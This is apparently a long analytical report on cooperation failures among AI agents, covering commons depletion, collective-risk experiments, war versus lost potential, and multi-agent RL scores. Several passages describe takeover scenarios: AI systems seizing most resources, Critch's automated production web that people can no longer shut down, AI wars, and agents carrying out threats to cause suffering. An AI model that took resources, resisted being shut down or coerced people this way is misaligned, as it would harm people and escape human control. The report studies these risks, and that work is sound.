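In a hypothetical example, four boats fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each boat can catch up to 10 tonnes a year. After each season, the remaining stock grows by 25%, up to the 100-tonne limit. If fewer than 40 tonnes remain, the fish permanently stop breeding.

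The boats could catch 5 tonnes each forever, because the 80 tonnes they left would grow back to 100. If each caught as much as it could, no fish would be left in the lake after three years.

| Year | Stock before fishing | Total catch | Stock after fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| 3 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

Each boat catches 28.75 tonnes in total and then nothing. With restraint, it would have caught more than that by the sixth year. Two years without fishing would still have refilled the lake after the first season, but after the second the stock is below 40 and cannot recover even if all fishing stops.

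A boat that catches an extra tonne today keeps all of it. That catch reduces next year's stock by 1.25 tonnes, but if the four boats share the shortfall equally, each loses only about 0.31 tonnes. A sole owner would bear the whole loss and would have a reason to wait. If three of the boats always catch 10 tonnes, the stock collapses in the fourth season even if the last boat catches nothing. Holding back would never earn that boat more than the 28.75 tonnes it gets by catching as much as it can, so depletion is an equilibrium.

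The damage can also take years to show. Suppose one boat takes one extra tonne in the first year, and all four then go back to catching 5 tonnes each. The missing fish do not breed, so the shortfall grows by a quarter every year. Every boat still brings home its normal catch until the eighteenth season, when the stock falls below 40 tonnes.

### Hardin's prediction and Ostrom's evidence

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of herdsmen who share a pasture. Each herdsman gets the whole benefit of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he predicted ruin for an "unmanaged" commons. A selfish user gains an advantage over the restrained ones,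 and some of them then give up their restraint to get a share while something is left.

An unmanaged commons can survive if its users are few or slow. Two boats could fish the lake at full capacity indefinitely, because together they would take only 20 tonnes a year. Overfishing would start if a third boat arrived or the first two bought bigger nets. AI agents could similarly deplete resources that people have never needed to ration. For example, restaurants needed no rules against booking every table in town when doing so took an afternoon of phone calls, but AI agents could do it much faster.

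Elinor Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond markets and states* (2009), gave evidence that many commons avoid ruin. In laboratory experiments, isolated and anonymous people overharvest. Just letting them talk reduces overharvesting and raises their joint payoffs, although game theory predicts that unenforceable promises will change nothing. Large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world also challenged the assumption that governments always look after such resources better than users do.

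Ostrom drew up eight principles for sustaining a commons. *Elinor Ostrom and Case Studies* lists several, including clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in making the rules, and monitoring. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* adds that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders do them, and that many people will punish free-riders at their own expense.

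Ostrom's evidence shows that ruin is not inevitable, but not that people or agents will govern every commons well. Her field studies were mostly of small, local communities, whose members could watch each other and change the rules. AI agents that meet once and do not recognize each other's names are more like the isolated volunteers in the laboratory.

### When the missing good is protection from disaster

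Some public goods prevent losses, as a sea wall does. If nobody provides them, people do not get to keep what they started with.

Milinski and colleagues designed an experiment on this problem, the collective-risk dilemma, in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the set-up. Each member of a group of six received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. The target was €120, so a fair share was €20 each. If the group reached the target, the organisers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept what they had left. If the group fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

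| Risk of losing everything | Expected payoff if nobody contributes | Payoff if everyone gives a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The bottom row is a less serious failure than it looks, because with a 10% risk the players had more to gain on average by keeping their money. With a 50% risk, keeping the money and contributing it paid the same. Contributing was clearly better for the group only with a 90% risk, and even then half the groups missed the target.

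Each player had only €40, so none could reach €120 alone. With a 90% risk of loss, the most a player could guarantee itself was an expected €4, by contributing nothing. If nobody contributed, the group was therefore at an equilibrium and at its security level, as in the ordinary public goods game, but its members lost everything nine times out of ten. This is still not mutual destruction in the strict sense, because the security level was already close to zero.

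The players also had to settle who would pay. Suppose three give €30 and three give €10. The group still reaches its target, and those who gave €30 keep €10, which is more than an expected €4. Each player would rather be one of the three who give less, so the players face a bargaining problem as well as a free-riding problem, and the group can run out of rounds while its members wait for each other.

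### Known and unknown thresholds

A known threshold can discourage free-riding by making every contribution decisive. *Strategic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2025), a university course chapter, uses a game in which each player who cuts pollution pays €250 and gives every player, including itself, a €100 benefit. In a second version, every player also loses €350 unless all of them cut pollution. With five players, the payoffs are as follows.

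| | No threshold | All must cut to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cuts | 250 | 250 |
| One player pollutes: its payoff | 400 | 50 |
| One player pollutes: payoff of each of the others | 150 | −200 |
| Everyone pollutes | 0 | −350 |
| Security level | 0 | −350 |

Without the threshold, a player gains 150 by polluting while the others cut, but with it, the same choice sets off the disaster and the player loses 200. Cutting is now the best reply if all the others cut. If anyone else pollutes, the disaster happens anyway, and cutting only lowers the player's payoff by a net 150. The game is now a coordination problem with a good equilibrium, where everyone cuts, and a ruinous one, where everyone pollutes. In the ruinous equilibrium, each player gets only its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

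Reaching the good equilibrium takes trust. Cutting has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all four others will cut is above 3/7. If they decide independently, each must be at least about 81% likely to cut. In a group of 100, each would have to be more than 99% likely to. Few real thresholds require every player to contribute, but one that comes close leaves little room for a faulty agent.

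People can often provide a public good if they talk first. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found this with groups of ten students in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made pledges, all nonbinding. Eight of ten groups reached the threshold. When the loss could be anywhere between €10 and €20, all ten groups did.

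But when the threshold itself was uncertain and could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, the groups bought 77 on average and all ten suffered the loss. They proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, but most members then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Buying all 200 chips would have removed the danger and left each member with €30 (including a €20 reserve that could not be spent on chips), compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

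The collapse occurs because, when the threshold is too uncertain, one more chip is worth less to its buyer than it costs. If the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the group has 149, the next chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. If the range is *R* chips wide, an expensive chip pays for itself only if 15/*R* + 0.05 is at least 1, so *R* can be no more than about 15.8.

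*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared behaviour on either side of this line.

| Where the threshold could lie | Width of range | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
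| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference. Better forecasts of a disaster may therefore not increase cooperation until they are very precise. A larger potential loss can also make the safe outcome an equilibrium at a wider range. With a range of 100 chips, the formula predicts that this happens once each player stands to lose at least €95. The experiment did not test losses that large, and even with them, buying nothing would remain an equilibrium.

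### Caring about the future

These experiments ended after one decision or ten rounds. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when actors share an environment indefinitely and risk its collapse. *Dynamic Interactions* (Barfuss, 2024) works through a two-actor version. In a good year, each actor gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −2. Each defector adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of collapse, and recovery takes 10,000 years on average.

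Defecting against a cooperator therefore gains an actor 2 a year and adds a 1% risk of collapse. If the actor values each year at 99% of the one before, its whole future is worth about 100 times a single year. The expected loss from a 1% risk to that future is about the same as the loss from spending one year in the collapsed world instead of the good one. This loss exceeds the gain from defecting if life after collapse is worse than −1 a year, and the tragedy then becomes a coordination problem. If life after collapse is worse than about −5.9, cooperating is best whatever the other actor does, even without agreements, reputation or punishment. Barfuss calls this outcome a comedy of the commons.

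Less patient actors are restrained only by a much worse disaster. If they value each year at 95% of the one before, the two critical values are about −8.9 and −13.7. Restraint is also harder with more actors, because each adds less to the risk. With 100 actors at the more patient rate, life after collapse would have to be worse than roughly −250 a year for cooperating to be an actor's best reply when all the others cooperate.

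*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk makes people discount the future more heavily, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction. In Barfuss's example, an otherwise patient actor that faced a separate 4% yearly risk of extinction would value the future at about the 95% rate. AI agents could also be short-sighted if their developers reward them for results within a single task or quarter.

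Geng and colleagues derived similar conditions for agents that learn by trial and error. In their model, a group shares a public good that becomes less productive after some members defect and recovers only when all cooperate. If the multiplier is 3 in the good state and 1.5 in the degraded one, cooperation is stable in both states only if the group has fewer than 3 + 1.5*γ* agents, where *γ* is the value they place on the next round relative to the current one. Agents that value the next round almost as much as the current one can sustain cooperation in a group of four, but even they cannot do so in a group of five.

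### Remedies and whether they suit AI agents

In the four-player game, a fine of more than 5 for keeping one's money would make contributing the best choice. But somebody has to impose the fine, and if punishing is costly, each player would rather leave it to the others. Many people punish free-riders even at their own expense. An AI agent that maximises its own reward would do so only if it expected to gain, unless its developers trained it to behave differently. Hammond and colleagues recommend research on incentives that agents give each other, and on adapting such methods to the most advanced models.

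Sanctions are easier to sustain when they consist of refusing to deal with outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer that restricted trade with countries that did not take part. A country that loses more from the restrictions than it gains by free-riding is better off joining, as long as the others do. Booking platforms could similarly turn away AI agents that have not agreed to common rules.

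This depends on knowing who an agent is. Geng and colleagues found that, under a simple scoring rule, reputation can sustain cooperation between pairs of learning agents if *γq* is greater than what the helper gives up divided by what the other agent gains. Here *γ* is how much agents value the next encounter relative to this one, and *q* is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation. If the helper gives up half of what the other agent gains and *γ* is 0.9, agents need to see reputations more than about 56% of the time. The model treats an agent whose reputation is hidden as a good one. A software agent that could return under a new name after every offence would benefit from that assumption, so sanctions and reputation both need identities that agents cannot easily replace.

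Contracts suit AI agents better than people in some ways, since software may be able to bind itself more firmly. But voluntary contracts tend to cover only part of the group. In Barfuss's pollution game without a threshold, an agreement among three of the five players gives each signatory 50 and each outsider 300. Nobody wants to switch sides, because a signatory who left would collapse the agreement and get 0, while an outsider who joined would drop to 150. Every player wants the agreement to exist but wants others to sign it, which makes signing a game of Chicken.

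A contract that takes effect only if all five players sign would give each of them 250. It works if they believe that a single refusal will end the deal, but this is hard to believe because the other four would still get 150 each by going ahead without the holdout. Agents that can make binding commitments could rule out such a four-player deal. But they could also commit early to staying out, which would add a race to commit first to the free-riding problem.

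A licence limiting each boat to 5 tonnes would save the lake, and a deposit on every booking would free most of the restaurant tables. This kind of exclusion would be easiest to apply to a digital commons, where accounts and usage limits often control access. Exclusion cannot help with a true public good such as a stable climate, because nobody can be shut out of it.

Talking is the easiest remedy, but it may not work as well among AI systems as it does among people. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved the results of groups facing a shared risk but did not change the behavior of genuine free-riders. An agent that cares only about its own return is likely to behave like those free-riders. It would still have a reason to keep a pledge when the threshold is known and its contribution is needed to reach it.

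## Deciding whether a loss is catastrophic

Two AI systems can wreck each other's property, or use up a resource they share, without causing a catastrophe. Clifton counts destructive conflict, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas all as failures of cooperation that could be catastrophic, so the type of failure does not settle how serious it is. Five questions help to settle it, and they are easiest to answer in this order:

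1. Against what baseline does the loss count?
2. Can anyone reverse it?
3. Is there a limit to how bad it can get?
4. Who outside the game bears it?
5. How likely is it?

### Working through the questions

Whether an outcome counts as a disaster can depend on the baseline. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI systems replace them in the work that all three now depend on. In the milder version, called relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may even grow richer, but AI systems direct almost all economic activity towards ends that have nothing to do with people. People are no poorer than today, but Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss compared with what people could have done with those resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle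 to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich, which is a loss on either baseline.

The security level is a third possible baseline, but it counts only the agents' own losses.

Whether anyone can reverse a loss often depends on when they try. The lake, for example, could recover after the first season of overfishing but not after the second. Permanence is also part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition of an existential catastrophe. The definition covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. On this definition, a future in which people live comfortably can still be an existential catastrophe if they can never achieve most of what was once possible for them.

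Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. The choice matters when recovery is unlikely but possible. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and AI systems take over most resources. People have a 5% chance of winning the resources back and reaching that future. Otherwise, the future is worth 10. The potential is still 100, so strictly it has not been lost, but the expected value has fallen to 14.5. Expected value also distinguishes an empty future from one full of suffering. Neither has any potential left, but the one full of suffering may be worth far less than 0.

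The two kinds of failure differ most in how bad they can get. Missed gains cannot exceed everything there was to gain. Suffering can make the value of the future negative, and how negative depends on how much suffering a war or an executed threat could cause. Free-riding can also make it negative, since people who run out of food suffer before they die.

Sometimes outsiders bear the whole loss. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which automated organisations, which make deals and hold money without human managers, begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. The three largest organisations avoid conflict by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Their agreement holds, but the factories use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen until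 humans can no longer survive.

The four boats on the lake all lose when the fish run out, so they would all gain from an agreement to catch less. Critch's story resembles this tragedy of the commons, but his machines do not need farmland or oxygen, so they have no reason of their own to protect them. Better bargaining between the AI systems would have saved the lake, but it would not save the people in Critch's story unless a party to the bargaining cared about them or the people had some power of their own.

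Probability comes last because the loss has to be specified first. A 2% chance of war means little without knowing whether the war would be short and its damage repairable, or whether it would kill everyone. Even then, the chance of a rare breakdown is hard to estimate.

The answers sort cases into four groups.

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Value destroyed | Alice pays for hostile advertisements, and Bob's business later recovers | Two countries' automated defences start a war that kills everyone |
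| Value forgone | Restaurant tables stand empty until the restaurants start charging deposits | People stay comfortable but never regain control of most resources |

The war in the table comes from another of Critch's stories. Each country sets its detection system to retaliate with full force, and then one of the systems malfunctions.

The kind of game does not determine the row. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* models a conflict between humans and AI systems as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the only equilibrium is for each side to try to destroy or permanently disempower the other. Races between AI companies, in which each firm lowers its safety standards to keep up with the rest, are also social dilemmas, but the players are firms, not AI systems.

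### The case that bargaining breakdown is worse

Clifton expects that the losses from failed bargaining could grow massively as the parties become more capable. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, uses the Cuban missile crisis to show how large such losses can already be. The American and Soviet governments would both have seen total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. Torges thinks both would probably have preferred complete surrender. If so, the war would have been mutual destruction in the strict sense, because either side could have surrendered instead. A similar standoff between AI systems with more advanced weapons could end much worse.

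Threats are dangerous in a different way from war. Much of a war's damage is a side effect of trying to win, but a threat works only if the target badly wants to avoid the harm. A threatener therefore looks for a harm that the target minds most and that is easy to carry out. If the target is an AI agent that faithfully serves people, the threatened harm will be something those people desperately want to prevent. This helps explain why the Center on Long-Term Risk believes that some of the largest s-risks (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) come from agents causing suffering on purpose.

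Spiteful agents might also cause harm for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that punishing others, or showing that one will accept losses to win, may have been so useful that people came to value the harm itself. But it leaves open how AI systems would come to want the particular kinds of harm that cause vast amounts of suffering.

Torges concludes that the worst breakdowns could lead to human extinction "or even worse outcomes". If some futures are worse than extinction, a breakdown can cause a loss greater than the whole value of the future it prevents.

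How much of this harm matters to people depends on what the AI systems value. Suppose an AI system cares only about the number of paper clips, and a rival carries out a threat to melt them. The first system would consider this a disaster, but people would lose only the resources that the two systems wasted. Two AI systems with goals that mean nothing to us could fight a war that both consider terrible but that causes little suffering. The argument from threats is therefore strongest when at least one of the systems has goals close to human ones.

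Another objection is that agents could fight a limited war and then resume bargaining, as states often do. Torges replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could make later bargaining impossible, and that uncertainty about the other side makes failure more likely. This shows that a war might not stay limited, but not how often that would happen. Capable agents would also have strong reasons, and perhaps new tools, to avoid war altogether.

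Torges's evidence that separately trained AI systems might disagree about fair terms comes partly from experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. Average offers among Western university students were usually between 42% and 48% of the sum, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies also find that people cooperate less with players from other cultures than with players from their own, but Torges calls this weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

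Clifton, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021, concedes that the case for working to prevent catastrophic conflict depends on values. He calls this work "more clearly important by downside-focused lights", meaning to people who prioritise preventing suffering, than on more mainstream views about the long-term future. He still thinks it could be extremely valuable on those views, because conflict could cause extinction, make other existential catastrophes more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of its potential. These reasons do not require giving suffering special weight, but people who give it none would have to compare war on equal terms with every other threat to the long-term future.

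### The case that lost potential is worse

Free-riding can happen without a failed threat or miscalculation, so it may be much more likely than a catastrophic war. If it also leads to permanent losses, it can be the greater danger even though no single moment looks like a disaster.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) takes this idea to its largest scale. It is about civilisations spreading between stars and does not discuss AI, but its argument applies to any agents that race for unclaimed resources. Colonists land at a star, build an economy and launch "seeds" that found new colonies elsewhere. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so each goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that colonists differ in what they value and that the expansion lasts long enough for the fastest colonists to take over its leading edge.

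Let *x* be the distance between one colony and the next, *T* the time from founding one to founding the next, and *G* the average number of surviving new colonies each colony produces. Colonists at the leading edge have to make the speed *x*/*T* as large as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or more. If *G* were greater than 1, they could trade some growth for speed, and those who did would pull ahead. So *G* is exactly 1 at the fastest sustainable speed. Each colony puts its resources into launching seeds, of which only one on average survives to found another colony.

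Even a little restraint then makes a group nearly disappear from the edge. Suppose a group keeps a tenth of its resources to enjoy, launches a tenth fewer seeds and tries to keep up the same speed. Each colony leaves 0.9 successors on average, so after 50 generations the group has about 0.5% as many colonies at the edge as it would have had without restraint. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that turns most of the easy kindling to ash.

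The result depends heavily on the number of generations. In the same calculation, the group would still have 73% as many colonies after only three. *Space races*, a reply to Hanson, makes this point about his model, in which settlers travel short distances and compete over many generations. Settlers who travel much further at each step would need few generations and limited resources. The paper's own long-range model does not optimise for speed, however, so competition within an expanding civilisation might still lead to different strategies.

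Hanson's model also predicts that large amounts of starlight and matter would go unused behind the leading edge, because collecting them would take too long to be worthwhile for colonists in a hurry. Slower colonists with different values could use these resources later. Hanson lists such later waves, property rights and coordination between colonies as important topics for further research. A patient agent could also imitate the fastest colonists during the race and start enjoying its resources afterwards, provided that its values survived. The paper shows how an open race can waste resources that everyone wanted, without showing that most of the future would be wasted.

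On Earth, the danger is that AI systems use up what people need. Critch and Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that an AI system nobody can stop will probably make the planet unlivable for people unless its developers make an effort to prevent this, because people can survive in only a small fraction of the states the Earth could be in. They call this human fragility. In one of their thought experiments, half of all people ten years from now can think a thousand times faster than today, which could lead to both kinds of failure. If the industries that speed up most are polluting ones, they could quickly ruin the environment. The upheaval could also set off many violent attempts to seize power.

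Critch's later stories describe a slower process. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, trade mostly with each other, and eventually form a "production web" that can run without people. For a long time, people get cheap goods and have few grounds to sue. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. Critch stresses that it does not matter which company takes which step, since competition pushes them all in the same direction. Fixing one company or one AI system would therefore not be enough.

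Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might be unable to reverse such a process. Wages make up around 60% of the American economy and consumer spending around 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Strikes, elections and revolts work partly because of this dependence. If AI systems replace people in all these roles, people lose both their influence and the means of regaining it. Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

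This story is only partly a case of conflict between AI systems, because much of it is about decisions by companies, governments and consumers. The part closest to such conflict is competition for land, energy and raw materials. If people's incomes double while the prices of these resources rise tenfold, people can afford only a fifth as much of them, however cheap entertainment and advice become. AI systems that bid against each other for land could cause this without intending to harm people.

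Competition might also work too slowly to cause such a loss. Suppose most owners of AI systems reinvest 99% of their income, while one small group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare, and each owner's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. By the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, the group's has grown almost 6,900-fold, so its wealth relative to theirs has fallen by only about 31%. If caring about human welfare costs this little, competition alone will not eliminate the owners who do so.

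Critch's stories suggest how the cost could be higher. In one variant, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose importance. A country that protects people then loses much of its industry, far more than a few percent of its income. The disagreement is largely about the size of this cost, which a story cannot measure.

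Coordination could stop the process as well. Critch and Krueger give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer. Their counterexample is the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, which resulted from competing firms' trading algorithms. They argue only that it is wise to prepare for the worse case, and do not predict which example the future will resemble.

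*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the account of Kulveit and colleagues, along with another gradual scenario, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. An interruption could help people if a serious but limited crisis made them act before the loss became permanent. It could also be a war, in which case the slow loss of potential and the sudden breakdown would be two stages of one catastrophe.

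### A worked comparison

Suppose again that the best possible future is worth 100. There is a 0.5 probability that free-riding permanently reduces this to 10, and a 0.02 probability that AI systems go to war and leave a future worth −50, which is worse than no future.

| | Free-riding | War |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Value of the future that remains | 10 | −50 |
| Loss if it happens | 90 | 150 |
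| Expected loss | 45 | 3 |

War is the worse outcome, but free-riding has 15 times its expected loss. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones, but they are useful for showing how much each assumption would have to change to alter the conclusion.

The two expected losses would be equal if war caused a loss of 45/0.02 = 2,250, leaving a future worth −2,150. They could also be made equal by giving extra weight to value below zero. With a weight of *w*, the loss from war is 100 + 50*w*, which reaches 2,250 when *w* is 43. The table shows the value of each assumption that would make the expected losses equal if the others stayed the same.

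| Assumption | In the example | Expected losses are equal at |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future after war | −50 | −2,150 |
| Weight on value below zero | 1 | 43 |
| Probability of war | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Probability of free-riding | 0.5 | about 0.033 |
| Value of the future after free-riding | 10 | 94 |
| Share of the future that the free-riding spoils | All of it | One fifteenth |

In the last row, the damage is reversible. If the value of the future builds up evenly over time and people restore the resource after a fifteenth of that time, the loss from free-riding, when it happens, is 6 instead of 90. Whether a depleted commons can recover therefore matters as much as how badly agents deplete it.

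Smaller changes can together have the same effect as a weight of 43, which may seem extreme. If the probability of war is 0.1, a weight of 7 makes the expected losses equal. If the probability of free-riding is also only 0.1, war has the greater expected loss without any extra weight, at 15 against 9.

A future worth −2,150 would be 21.5 times as bad as the best future is good. If a war produced that future by turning every resource to causing suffering, each unit of resources would have to do 21.5 times as much harm as the good it could have done. If the war used only 1% of resources to cause suffering and wasted the rest, the ratio would have to be 2,150. People who believe that the worst suffering outweighs any amount of happiness will not find these ratios strange. Anyone who thinks that happiness and suffering are roughly symmetrical will need a much higher probability of war to reach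 the same conclusion.

Changing the baseline has an even larger effect. Suppose a future in which the world stays as it is today would be worth 5, and we measure losses from there. Free-riding then causes no loss, because its outcome is worth 10. War still causes a loss of 55, or an expected loss of 1.1. So even if two people agree on every probability, one who wants only to avoid making things worse than today should worry only about war, while one who counts everything people could have achieved should worry mostly about free-riding.

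Reducing the risk of one of these losses can also increase the risk of the other. Torges suggests that AI developers who don't know which agreements would be best for them may settle for any that both sides can accept. This makes a catastrophic breakdown less likely, but people could miss out on much of the value they might have gained from space. Torges notes that, on some views, this would be a tragedy not worth risking.

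In the example, leaving free-riding aside, suppose such a settlement halves the probability of war to 0.01 but reduces the value of the best possible future from 100 to 95. The expected value of the future falls from 97 to 93.55, so the extra safety does not justify the loss. The settlement becomes worthwhile if value below zero is given a weight of about 8 or more.

Expected losses also do not show where effort would do the most good. In the example, halving the risk of war would reduce the expected loss by 1.5, while lowering the probability of free-riding by one percentage point would reduce it by only 0.9. Work on war would then be the better choice if the first change took no more effort than the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than also achieving everything else people want, and that few researchers work on preventing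 it. It adds that general work on alignment and cooperation may be the better route, and that making an AI system avoid conflict after alignment has failed may be harder than preventing that failure.

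## What average return shows and misses in multi-agent learning experiments

Researchers can study small versions of such failures in simulations, though they can't let powerful AI systems go to war to find out how likely the failures are. In deep multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several neural networks share an environment, and each learns by trial and error which actions earn it more reward. Most of the environments are grid worlds in which agents collect apples or coins. An experiment produces millions of moves, so researchers reduce the results to a few scores. Their choice of scores determines which failures they can detect.

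### What the scores average over

Most scores start from an agent's return, the sum of its rewards in one episode. An episode is a single run of the game, often about 1,000 time steps long.

| Score | How researchers calculate it | What it combines |
|---|---|---|
| Return of one agent | Add up its rewards in an episode | Time steps |
| Collective return | Add up the returns of all agents | Time steps and agents |
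| Per-capita return | Divide the collective return by the number of agents | Time steps and agents |
| Focal per-capita return | Average the returns of the agents under test only | Time steps and tested agents, leaving out their partners |

Researchers usually average the result again over many episodes and several training runs. Each step loses information. If five agents collect 100 apples each, their collective return is 500 and their per-capita return is 100. Both scores stay the same if two agents collect 250 each and the other three collect none.

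Each agent learns to maximise its own rewards rather than any group score, and later rewards count for less. At a common setting, a reward counts for 1% less with each step of delay, so an apple 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth of an apple now, even though both apples count equally in the researchers' score.

### Returns that recover while fighting spreads

Perolat and colleagues built a commons in which apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An empty spot with more than four apples around it has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple. With one or two apples nearby, the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero until the next episode. An agent can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps.

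They argue that no single number can adequately describe a group with mixed motives, so they use four measures, each averaged over episodes. Here *N* is the number of agents, *T* the number of steps, *R*<sub>i</sub> the return of agent *i*, and *t*<sub>i</sub> the average time at which that agent collects its rewards.

- Efficiency: *U* = Σ*R*<sub>i</sub> / *T*
- Equality: *E* = 1 − Σ<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j</sub>|*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>| / (2*N*Σ*R*<sub>i</sub>)
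- Sustainability: *S* = Σ*t*<sub>i</sub> / *N*
- Peace: *P* = (*NT* − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / *T*

Efficiency is the collective return per time step. The paper's text describes it as an average over players, but the formula adds up their returns. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same. In the example with five agents, it is 1 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. Sustainability is high if agents are still finding apples late in the episode. Peace is the average number of agents in play. If each of twelve agents is hit ten times in 1,000 steps and so misses 250 of them, peace falls from 12 to 9.

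In the first of three training phases, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered around and ate whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. The agents also learned that tagging gained them nothing and mostly stopped, so peace rose.

Then they became so good at harvesting that, at the worst point, no apples were left by about halfway through an episode. Efficiency fell to less than half its starting level, so trained agents collected fewer than half as many apples as agents moving at random. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the collapse came from sharing the resource, not from an inability to learn restraint.

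From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, and eventually they slightly exceeded their original levels. The agents had learned to shoot each other, and with more of them in time-out, fewer were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to grow back. They began by tagging rivals when apples were scarce, and later did so even when apples were more plentiful, while peace declined steadily. Someone who saw only the efficiency and sustainability curves might wrongly conclude that the agents had learned to hold back. In a comparison without the beam, the agents ended up harvesting much less sustainably.

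Average return therefore showed the depletion clearly, but it rose as the fighting spread. The fighting was not mutual destruction. Tagging carries no direct penalty for either agent. The target loses 25 steps of harvesting and the shooter loses a little time, while the apples the target would have eaten remain for others. Tagging therefore lets agents exclude rivals from a commons with little loss to themselves. When Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents tag, that agent guarded its own territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the others, who mostly depleted the rest of the map.

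The researchers also estimated the payoffs of policies that tag and policies that don't. Late in training, tagging gave an agent a higher return no matter how many others refrained, so the only equilibrium of this simplified game was for everyone to tag. The average return would have been highest with seven non-taggers. The fighting was therefore more like free-riding than like a crash in Chicken, which is never an equilibrium.

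### When the reward includes the damage

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two games in which fighting destroys much more reward. Harvest is a commons like the one above. Cleanup is a public goods game in which waste collects in a river and apples stop growing if nobody removes it. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent earns more by picking apples while others clean. In both games an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. An apple is worth 1 point, so a single fine destroys as much reward as 51 apples provide.

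Ordinary self-interested agents did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues then gave agents an aversion to inequality by adding two penalties to their reward, one for earning less than other agents and one for earning more.

In Cleanup, groups of five agents averse to being ahead earned a high collective return, and two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. In Harvest, aversion to being behind was more effective. One agent out of five with this aversion could be enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable, because it fined the agents that took too much.

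An example shows why the agent would give up points to fine others. Suppose it has 10 points and four others have 20 each. At the paper's strongest setting for this aversion, the agent subtracts 5 times its average shortfall, which gives it an adjusted score of 10 − 50 = −40. If it fines one of the others, it drops to 9 points and its target drops to −30. Its shortfall is now 11 against three agents and zero against the fourth, so its adjusted score rises to about −33, while the group's actual total falls from 90 to 39.

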